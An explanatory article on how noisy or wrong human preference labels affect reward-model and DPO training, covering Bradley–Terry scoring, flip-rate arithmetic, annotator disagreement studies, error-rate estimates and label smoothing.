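# How much training should treat human judgments as ground truth

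## How a human judgment becomes a training target

AI developers rely on human judgments to teach systems qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as what makes one summary clearer or one reply more helpful than another. The people who supply these judgments as training data, called annotators, often work fast and for pay, and some of their judgments are wrong. Ordinary training still treats each recorded judgment as the correct answer. Several techniques allow for wrong judgments, each based on an assumption about how people err. Some treat the recorded answer as probable rather than certain, some change the mathematics of training so that errors do less damage, some estimate how reliable each annotator is, and some give more weight to judgments that people made with confidence.

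Much of the recent work is on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and the human judgment is usually a comparison between two pieces of text.

### From a click to a score

The annotator reads a prompt and two answers and clicks on the one they think is better. This produces a preference pair, which is the two answers with a label marking the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a real pair from the PRISM dataset. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred the longer answer, perhaps because of the name or the caution. The label doesn't record the reason or how sure the annotator was.

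To learn from such clicks, a developer needs a link between the quality of answers and the choices people make. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden quality score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 0.73 probability of winning and a lead of 2.20 gives it 0.90. Equivalently, the difference in scores equals the log-odds of the choice, log(p / (1 − p)), with natural logarithms throughout. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

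A reward model is trained on preference pairs to score answers, and its scores then guide further training. Engineers usually build one by replacing the layer of a language model that predicts words with a layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, training reduces a quantity called the loss, −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score, a is the answer the annotator preferred, and b is the other answer. The loss shrinks as the score of a rises relative to the score of b.

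The second stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Without a constraint, the language model drifts into writing strange text that scores well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that preference training starts from. A number β sets the strength of the penalty.

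### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, merges the two stages. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective, reward minus penalty, and used the fact that its best solution has a known form. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the same probability under the reference model. The ideal model then satisfies

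π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, there only to make the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute it for a language model. But the equation also gives the score in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z terms cancel. What remains is the margin, h:

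h = β log [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] − β log [π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)].

The DPO loss for one pair of answers is −log σ(h), where the margin h measures, on the log-odds scale, how strongly the model in training favours the answer labelled better. The margin is negative when the model favours the other answer. The reward model's loss has the same form, with h equal to r(a) − r(b), the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other.

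Before the first step of DPO, the model equals its reference, so the margin h is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.5, a margin of 2.20 means that the odds of producing answer a rather than answer b are 81 times what they were under the reference model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a positive margin does not mean answer a is more probable than answer b, and that both answers can lose probability while the margin grows.

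The loss weights each pair's effect on the model in proportion to 1 − σ(h). If the model already agrees with the label, with h = 2.20, the pair has weight 0.1. If it disagrees by the same amount, the pair has weight 0.9. Rafailov and colleagues thought this weighting important because a version without it could make the language model degenerate. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *ROPO* that the weighting also makes a wrong label affect the model most when the model is right.

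### In what sense the label counts as the truth

Suppose first that many people label the same pair, and that a share q of them prefer answer A. Let h be the margin in favour of A. The average loss is

−q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h),

and its slope is σ(h) − q. The loss therefore bottoms out where σ(h) = q, which is to say at h = log(q / (1 − q)). Wills and colleagues state this as a general lemma, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that a reward model recovers the observed frequencies of choice whenever some set of Bradley–Terry scores can produce them. Under these conditions training does not take any single click as the truth. It takes the frequency of clicks as the truth, and if nine people in ten prefer A, the model learns 0.9.

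Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) writes that the usual pipeline assumes annotators are interchangeable, so one label is enough. With one label, the observed frequency of the preferred response is 1, and the formula puts the best margin at infinity. The loss falls from 0.105 at a margin of 2.20 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, but it never reaches zero. A model flexible enough to set each pair's margin separately can therefore keep lowering its loss indefinitely by making its predictions more certain.

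Collecting a few labels per pair does not solve this. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a pair of answers where annotators prefer the better one with probability 0.8. Three annotators will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). When they do, the ideal DPO model for those data gives the losing answer a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so β no longer keeps the model close to the reference model. They argue that reward models suffer less in practice because developers regularise them. Their scores then stay well short of infinity, and the second-stage penalty can still restrain the model. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no separate reward model.

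Real training stops well short of the limit. Developers make few passes over the data, and a model cannot set each margin separately because it uses the same parameters for every pair. Labels on a thousand similar questions therefore act somewhat like a thousand labels on one question. The strength of this effect depends on the model and the data, and nothing in the loss determines where training should stop.

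### Close calls and wrong labels

Bradley–Terry already allows for disagreement. If A is truly preferred with probability 0.9, one choice in ten goes to B, and nobody has made a mistake: the answers are close enough in quality that people differ, or the same person would choose differently on another day. A wrong label is something else. The annotator meant A, and the record shows B, because of a slip, a lapse of attention or a fault in the software. (Whether every pair has a correct label at all is a further question.)

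Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, separate the two by splitting annotation into stages. In the first stage a choice comes out of the Bradley–Terry model with probability p. In the second, something reverses the recorded label with probability ε, the flip rate. The chance that the record shows A is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If people prefer the better of two answers with probability 0.9, and 20% of their labels are flipped at random regardless of what the answers contain, the observed frequency is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, less than half their original value. Of 100 recorded labels, 26 favour the worse answer, of which 18 are flips and 8 are correctly recorded minority choices. Another two flips are among the 74 labels that favour the better answer, where a reversed minority choice looks the same as a majority one.

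A model trained on enough of these labels learns a 0.74 probability that A is preferred to B. With β = 0.5, this raises the odds of A against B about 8-fold over the reference model, compared with 81-fold for clean labels. In general, randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the distance between p and one half by 1 − 2ε, here 0.6, so the better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. But the flips weaken preferences most in the clearest cases.

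| True preference | Observed with 20% flips | True log-odds | Learned log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Even for the most one-sided pair, the log-odds cannot exceed 1.39, the value for a frequency of 0.8. As a result, a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one look almost equally bad.

This squeezing also means that the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits the data. If A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.9, the model adds the log-odds to get 4.39 for A over C, so A should win 98.8% of the time. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the first two comparisons have log-odds of 1.05 each, which add up to 2.09, but the observed log-odds of A over C are only 1.34. No set of scores fits all three comparisons. Wills and colleagues show that a bigger model does not fix this kind of failure,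 because the obstacle is the use of scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the scores whose predictions are closest on average to the observed frequencies.

A pair with a true preference of 0.74 and no flips also produces 0.74, as does one with a true preference of 0.98 and a flip rate of 25%. Recovering the true preference of 0.9 therefore requires something beyond the clicks on that pair: a flip rate measured elsewhere, a record of each annotator's past errors, a statement of confidence, or an assumption.

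### Three places where doubt can enter

It helps to write the ordinary loss in a more general form:

w × [−t log σ(h) − (1 − t) log σ(−h)].

Here t is the target and w is the weight of the example. Ordinary training sets both to 1 for every pair.

Lowering t below 1 gives a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1 instead of a definite choice. With t = 0.9, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20 and rises if the margin grows further. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses soft labels by adding label smoothing to DPO.

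Lowering the weight w reduces a pair's influence relative to other pairs, but it does not change the margin that minimizes that pair's loss. If the target t is 1, that margin is infinite even at a weight of 0.1, so a flexible model with enough training time will still move toward it, only more slowly. Estimates of an annotator's reliability and statements of confidence can be used to set either the weight or the target, but the two uses are not equivalent.

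The remaining option is to replace −log σ with a function of a different shape, such as one that flattens out for pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts, so that a badly wrong label has less influence on training. Robust DPO (rDPO) instead subtracts a multiple of the loss for the reversed label, so that the effects of random label flips cancel on average.

### Random flips in uncorrected training

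Experiments can measure how much damage flipped labels do in practice, but it is hard to know which labels are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, avoided this problem by training a large reward model and treating its scores as correct. They used it to label pairs of answers written by a smaller language model of 770 million parameters. Then they corrupted the labels by set amounts, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and used the reward model to compare its new answers with those from before DPO. This gives a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answers to another's. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant.

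Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise the trained model still won more than half its comparisons, and at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it won slightly less than half. Increasing β or adding dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, did not generally help and sometimes made results worse.

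Gao and colleagues tried three sources of noise: random flips, choices drawn from a Bradley–Terry-type model, and labels from a reward model with random errors added to its scores. At equal noise rates, the three did about equal harm. This is a little surprising, because Bradley–Terry noise falls mostly on close pairs, where a mistake should do less harm. "Noise" in this experiment means any label that disagrees with the large reward model, even on a close pair. None of the three sources favours, say, long answers over short ones, so the experiment doesn't test systematic errors. The model was also tiny by present standards.

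Wu ran a comparable test on reward models, using 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. After randomly swapping 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels, Wu trained two kinds of model on the resulting data, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion. Wu then used 8,552 held-out pairs to measure accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher) and the average margin between the two scores.

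The margin fell faster than accuracy as swaps increased, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have noticed very little of the early decline. The margin had halved by 16.3% swaps in DeBERTa and by 32.6% in Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by 0.9 points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance.

The arithmetic of label flips predicts most of this. Accuracy depends on the sign of the margin, which random flips don't change, but even a few flips shrink the margin's size. The log-odds should halve at a flip rate of 18.75% for a pair with a true preference of 0.9, and at 25% for a near-tie. DeBERTa's result is close to this prediction. Gemma's figure is higher than the formula allows for any pair, probably because a single pass over the data left the model short of its minimum loss.

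A smaller margin makes a reward model less useful for choosing between answers. Wu had another language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, took the answer each reward model scored highest, and rescored those picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. That model's own picks scored 0.335 points higher than a random answer. The gain shrank as swaps increased and vanished at 50%. Yet every reward model, including the one trained with 50% swaps, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Although the labels at 50% were random, that model's scores tracked answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

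Which pairs were swapped mattered as much as how many. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, most of the signal survived. Swapping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa then disagreed with its clean version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% after random swaps at the same rate. So when errors aren't random, the flip rate alone is a poor guide to the harm they do.

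Wu infers that 10 to 15% of the labels were already wrong in the 0% condition, because the researchers who built the dataset agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time. If the true figure is 12%, swapping 16.3% of the labels at random leaves about 24% wrong, so DeBERTa's margin halved at a total error rate well above the 16.3% shown on the chart.

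## When a human label counts as wrong, and how often it is

Wu's estimate that 10 to 15% of the labels were already wrong comes from how often the dataset's researchers and its annotators disagreed. Treating disagreement as error means assuming that every pair has a correct label and that someone chose the wrong one whenever the two groups disagreed. Techniques that correct for wrong labels also assume that a correct label exists, which is more plausible in some cases than in others.

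If an annotator means to click on answer A and hits B, the label is wrong by any standard. If someone with no medical training compares two answers about the dose of a drug and picks the more fluent one, which is false, the label accurately records their preference. It is wrong only if the question was which answer is true. Two other annotators may label the same pair differently because one wants a paragraph and the other wants a page, and neither has made a mistake. Political questions are harder still, because people may disagree about who is entitled to settle them as well as about the answers. An annotator who sees two nearly identical greetings may have no preference but still has to choose one.

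### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether such labels are wrong depends on what the annotators are there to do. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human preferences.) Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators.

In the first case, called extension, annotators label examples on behalf of designers who lack the time to judge them all. A label is wrong when the designers would have judged differently, and they may overrule it freely. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project worked largely this way. Its staff wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

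In the second role, annotators supply evidence about something the designers want to know. If that is a fact, such as the right dose, a label is wrong when it doesn't match the fact. The designers may instead want to know what a community thinks, such as whether people find it offensive when a chatbot repeats the swear words in a song. Annotators who report their own view can hardly be wrong about it unless they slip up, but the sample can misrepresent the community if the annotators don't resemble it.

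The third role is authority. The annotators decide, somewhat like a small legislature, and their verdict gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. No outside standard determines whether the verdict is correct, though an annotator can still record a vote by mistake, and Coyne requires that a ruling on harmfulness at least be a reasonable view of harmfulness. A lone annotator lacks this authority, which Coyne derives from random or representative selection together with the developer's consent. Crowd workers whom a company recruits because they are available and cheap do not obviously qualify, so a developer can't defend an odd label in an ordinary dataset by saying that the annotator had the right to decide.

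Coyne treats judgments of factual accuracy as evidence about facts, and judgments of offensiveness as evidence about preferences. Politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, fall under authority. Tone and style fall mainly under extension because, in Coyne's view, the designers own the product. On that view, one of the two annotators who wanted different lengths is wrong after all, but only in the sense of departing from the house style.

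The number of wrong labels depends on which of these definitions is used. If the true preference for A is 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped at random, 74 of 100 recorded labels favour A and 26 favour B. If the labels are evidence of what people prefer, the 20 flipped labels are wrong, but the unflipped labels for B are correct because they record a real minority preference that the model should learn. If A is factually right and B factually wrong, the 26 labels for B are wrong, and the 2 labels flipped from B to A are right by accident. If the designers prefer B and want annotators to extend their judgment, the 74 labels for A are wrong. The model's ideal predicted preference for A is 0.9 in the first case, 1 in the second and 0 in the third.

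Developers seldom tell annotators which role they have. InstructGPT's developers told them to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't say by whose standard. Anthropic's researchers, who collected the conversations that Wu used, mostly let workers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why annotators agree so little, and recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities, each with its own role. Coyne concedes that this costs more and leaves open how to weigh the judgments when they conflict. Usually, though, annotators judge truth, tone and length together with one click, so no single definition of error fits the resulting label.

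### What annotators disagree about

Most published datasets keep only one verdict per pair, so readers can't see where annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual verdicts behind two of them. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They strongly favoured opposite answers on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

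The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing several causes per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

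The remaining categories concern refusals. In MultiPref, 20% of the diverging pairs involved two different ways of refusing a request, while HelpSteer2 had no such pairs. In one example of an unclear prompt, a user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. Both answers did what the user asked, one by introducing itself as a server and the other by printing a command prompt and waiting.

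Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve individual taste or unclear prompts, and that most do not come from annotator error. Their counts support this, with some reservations. They inferred the causes from the text rather than asking the annotators. A long answer with an invented fact falls under both length and mistakes, so a disagreement over length may also involve an annotator who missed the invention. And the three researchers who sorted the causes agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

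Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on data that included every verdict, but the models still favoured one answer about as decisively when people disagreed as when they agreed. The researchers also restored the examples with the most disagreement, which the public release of HelpSteer2 had left out. Removing such examples makes a dataset look cleaner but doesn't make the annotators more accurate.

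### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotators have no real preference between the responses they compare. They start from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later work suggested that many respondents have no opinion and answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

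Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when someone misreads it. The fourth type is a genuine preference, which may be strong or weak.

The researchers looked for evidence in PRISM, a dataset whose annotators scored single answers on a 100-point scale and sometimes scored the same exchange more than once. In 44 cases, the same person gave an identical prompt and answer scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.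 The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine but unsettled.

Those shares cover only cases the researchers selected because the scores clashed, so they don't show that 57% of all annotations express no real preference. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by content, so a clash over a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition. A wider count of nearly identical exchanges found score gaps of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 comparisons, or 20%. But a person's scores can drift without changing which of two answers they prefer, for example if they rate everything lower on one day.

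One objection is that existing noise models can already account for these problems. If someone picks A three times in four, a developer can treat that as a weak preference and train toward 0.75. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but not for non-attitudes, which hold no information about values, or for choices that depend on the question's wording. For non-attitudes, the objection seems stronger than they allow, provided there are enough labels. A person who clicks at random chooses A half the time, so training on many such labels would correctly teach the model to be indifferent. With only one label per pair, though, the ordinary loss trains the model as if that random choice were a certain preference.

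Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the view that unstable answers average out in a large dataset. Their evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators therefore tended to be more lenient, and averaging doesn't remove a systematic bias. Some of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be an artifact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also haven't tested whether dropping inconsistent annotators gives a better reward model, which they call an open question.

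Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that people weren't paying attention. They say that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and phrasing. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of ratings on equivalent prompts with different wording were more than 30 points apart, though this comes from only three pairs of prompts. The researchers grant that nobody knows how common such responses are elsewhere, and that people probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

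### Swapped choices

Wu tested how firmly people hold to a choice seconds after making it. The method comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which psychologists secretly swapped the photograph a person had picked for the one they had rejected. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers from the Anthropic dataset and clicked on the better one in each pair. After half of these choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked for reasons, but four of these pages instead showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

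The 50 participants each saw four swaps, for a total of 200. They objected to 18 of these, or 9%, and 39 participants objected to none. One participant had preferred an explanation that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some participants probably noticed a swap without reporting it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's written reasons explicitly mentioned it, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, several of them only in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that whether they noticed makes no difference to a developer, who gets the wrong label either way.

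The swap came after the click, when a developer would normally have recorded the label already, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were mistaken or random. It does show that annotators are unlikely to notice a wrongly recorded label when someone shows it to them, and that a sensible written reason for a label is weak evidence that the annotator meant to choose it. Wu recalls one such recording fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from a language model. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

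### From agreement to an error rate

The cheapest way to estimate error is to give two people the same pair. Suppose that the pair has one correct label and that each person misses it with probability e, independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

d = 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

If two annotators each mislabel 20% of pairs, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs. Treating the disagreement rate as the error rate therefore overstates how often each annotator is wrong, even when every disagreement comes from an error.

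People can disagree without anyone making a mistake. If 90% of people prefer response A, two people picked at random disagree 18% of the time. If errors then flip 20% of the labels at random, the share favoring A falls to 74% and disagreement rises to 38%. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators could come from an error rate of 24.5% on each side with no differences of taste, or from no errors at all if people typically split about 75 to 25 over a pair of responses. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. It also misses any error that both people make, because they then agree on the wrong answer.

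Agreement also varies with the question. *TaP* (2025), a project for generating preference data automatically, had people judge 300 pairs by choosing A, B or a tie. They agreed nearly 80% of the time, compared with 60 to 75% in the earlier work it cites. Language models' judgments on the same task matched more than 90% of the time, but similar systems could easily make the same mistakes.

### Repeated questions

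When the same person judges the same comparison twice, differences between people can't explain a changed answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, and had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one answer only slightly better, they repeated the choice in 17 of 29 cases (59%), close to the 50% expected by chance. If each person picked their usual favourite with probability 0.8 each time, they would repeat their choice 68% of the time. The sample is small, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, treating the comparisons as independent.

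Developers would like to know whether such reversals come from carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. Guesses are right half the time, so guessing on some share of pairs does as much harm as flipping the labels on half that share at random. For example, guessing on 40% of pairs lowers a true preference of 0.9 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, as does a 20% flip rate.

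An expert who labels the same pairs will agree with this annotator with probability

1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2),

where p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers A and q the probability that the expert does. If both are 0.9, the expert agrees with a fully careful annotator 82% of the time and with one who guesses on 40% of pairs 69% of the time. An employer can detect that difference. If both are 0.6, the two rates are 52% and 51.2%, and telling the annotators apart would take an enormous number of checks. On three real datasets with many close calls, Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test needs 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. A company that can afford so many expert checks, they remark, could have the experts do the annotation.

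They propose repeated questions instead. A careful annotator reverses a repeated choice with probability δ/2, so the two labels match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

This no longer depends on how evenly a pair divides the population, and it works well if δ is small, as Liu and colleagues expect. The 68% from the three-day test makes a small δ doubtful. It implies that η(1 − δ) is 0.36, which could mean that the participants guessed on 64% of the pairs, or that they were careful throughout and changed their minds on 32%. Matching labels can't distinguish these cases, because η and δ appear in the formula only in the product η(1 − δ). Repetition also doesn't catch non-experts who prefer a fluent false answer, since they will probably prefer it again.

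### Questions with known answers

Labeling errors are easy to count when the right answer is already known, and the cleanest figures come from photographs. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected three new human labels for each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes such as horse and truck. The error rate depended on how these labels were used. A single label was wrong 17 to 18% of the time. Combining the three cut the rate to 9%, while choosing a wrong label whenever there was one among the three raised it to 40%.

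Preference work has few questions with known correct answers, so developers plant easy ones. These can identify annotators who aren't reading, but they are little help in measuring the accuracy of those who are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used planted questions in a study where people rated how similar two texts were. In some pairs the texts were identical, and in the second round 15 of 16 judgments on those pairs gave the top score of 5. On ordinary pairs, however, the annotators' agreement was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

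People can also contradict a known answer because they are judging something else. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences between recordings of a simulated robot hand with the simulator's reward. The two disagreed in 55% of cases on one dataset and 60% on another. The paper treats this as noise in the labels, but random clicking would contradict the reward only about half the time, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for 60%. More likely, the viewers were judging something the reward doesn't measure, such as how smooth the movement looked. Whether that makes their labels wrong depends again on whether they were supposed to reproduce the designers' standard.

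### Labels that a model contradicts

Checking labels by hand is slow, so developers also use software, which usually trains a model on the labels and flags those that the model's predictions contradict. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran one such program, Cleanlab, on five public datasets, including HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu used.

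| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues present these shares as estimated noise, but the tenfold difference between HH-RLHF and HelpSteer is better explained by what the labels mean than by careless annotators. Pan and colleagues score single answers, and their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, which indicates that they split each pair in two. But "chosen" in that dataset means only better than the alternative. When both answers are good, one is still labelled "rejected", and a model that correctly scores that answer on its own will contradict the label. The two datasets with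 high flagged shares both record comparisons, while HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF include ratings of each answer on its own, which suit this kind of check much better.

*RLTHF* (2025), which presents a method for directing human effort to the hardest examples, checked HH-RLHF another way and got a different figure. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels and found that it contradicted 25% of them. The share was 20% for TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They reversed the contradicted labels in both datasets and treated the result as the truth for the rest of their experiments. Language models trained with DPO on the modified datasets improved more than models trained on the originals, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled.

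Many of the reversed labels may still have been right. Even a perfect model that always picks the answer most people prefer would contradict some correct labels. On the pair with a true preference of 0.9 and 20% flips, it would contradict 26 of 100 labels, 8 of which correctly record a minority view. With no flips, it would still contradict 10 labels, or 40 on a pair with a true preference of 0.6. Real models are less accurate, and they learn from the labels they are supposed to check. If most annotators reward a confident tone, the model learns to do the same, and may flag the labels of the few who noticed that the confident answer was false.

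### The range of 20 to 40%

Papers on noisy preferences often say that 20 to 40% of preference labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues gave that range in 2024 and supported it with a table of earlier results. Only one row of the table gives an error rate for people, 19 to 37%, and the rest cover reward models and language models acting as judges. Liu and colleagues later wrote that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets, citing four works that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models and AI judges.

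The human figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Gao and colleagues attribute it to crowd workers, but the figure they use is from the MT-Bench part, for which the researchers recruited 58 people they considered experts, mostly graduate students, to compare answers to 80 questions. The researchers measured the probability that two randomly chosen judges agree. They had no correct answers to compare the votes with, so 19 to 37% is a rate of disagreement between judges.

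If all that disagreement came from independent mistakes on pairs with one correct answer, the formula above would put each person's error rate at 11 to 25%. Differences of taste, which Zhang and colleagues found behind most disagreements, would lower that estimate. Mistakes that the judges shared would raise it, by an amount that can't be worked out from agreement rates. So for ordinary chatbot answers, 40% is far too high as an estimate of random flips, and even 20% is nearer the top of the plausible range than the bottom. Several training methods require the developer to supply a flip rate, and entering 0.3 because two annotators disagree on 30% of pairs would be too high. Independent errors at a rate of about 0.18 would produce that much disagreement, and the rate is lower still if some of the disagreements reflect different preferences.

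## Label smoothing and the conservative preference loss

The simplest way to account for a flip rate ε in training is to lower the target t from 1 to 1 − ε for every pair. A developer who thinks 20% of the labels are wrong trains towards a probability of 0.8 instead of 1. This is called label smoothing, and it was first used in image classification to address a different problem.

### From image classes to preference pairs

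Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). An image classifier gives each of K classes a probability, and the usual target is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for all the others. No finite scores reach that target, so training keeps widening the gap between the top score and the rest. The researchers thought this made the network overconfident and less able to adapt. Their new target was

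(1 − r) + r/K for the labelled class, and r/K for each other class,

where r is the smoothing rate. On average, this is the same as replacing the label, with probability r, by a class drawn at random from all K. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, give an example with three classes: at r = 0.3, a picture labelled "dog" has a target of 0.8 for dog, 0.1 for cat and 0.1 for deer. Szegedy and colleagues set r to 0.1 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the share of images that the network misclassified fell from 23.1% to 22.8%. They weren't trying to deal with wrong labels, and r was the same for every image.

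Label smoothing turned out to improve networks' confidence estimates more than their accuracy. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) measured the average gap between how confident a network was and how often it was right. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, smoothing cut the gap from 0.150 to 0.024. But dividing all the scores by one well-chosen number after ordinary training cut it to 0.021. In 2020, Lukasik and colleagues reported a second use for smoothing, which is that it also helps when some of the labels are wrong.

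Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied the idea to preference pairs in a 2023 note and called the result conservative DPO, or cDPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the loss as

(1 − ε) × [−log σ(h)] + ε × [−log σ(−h)].

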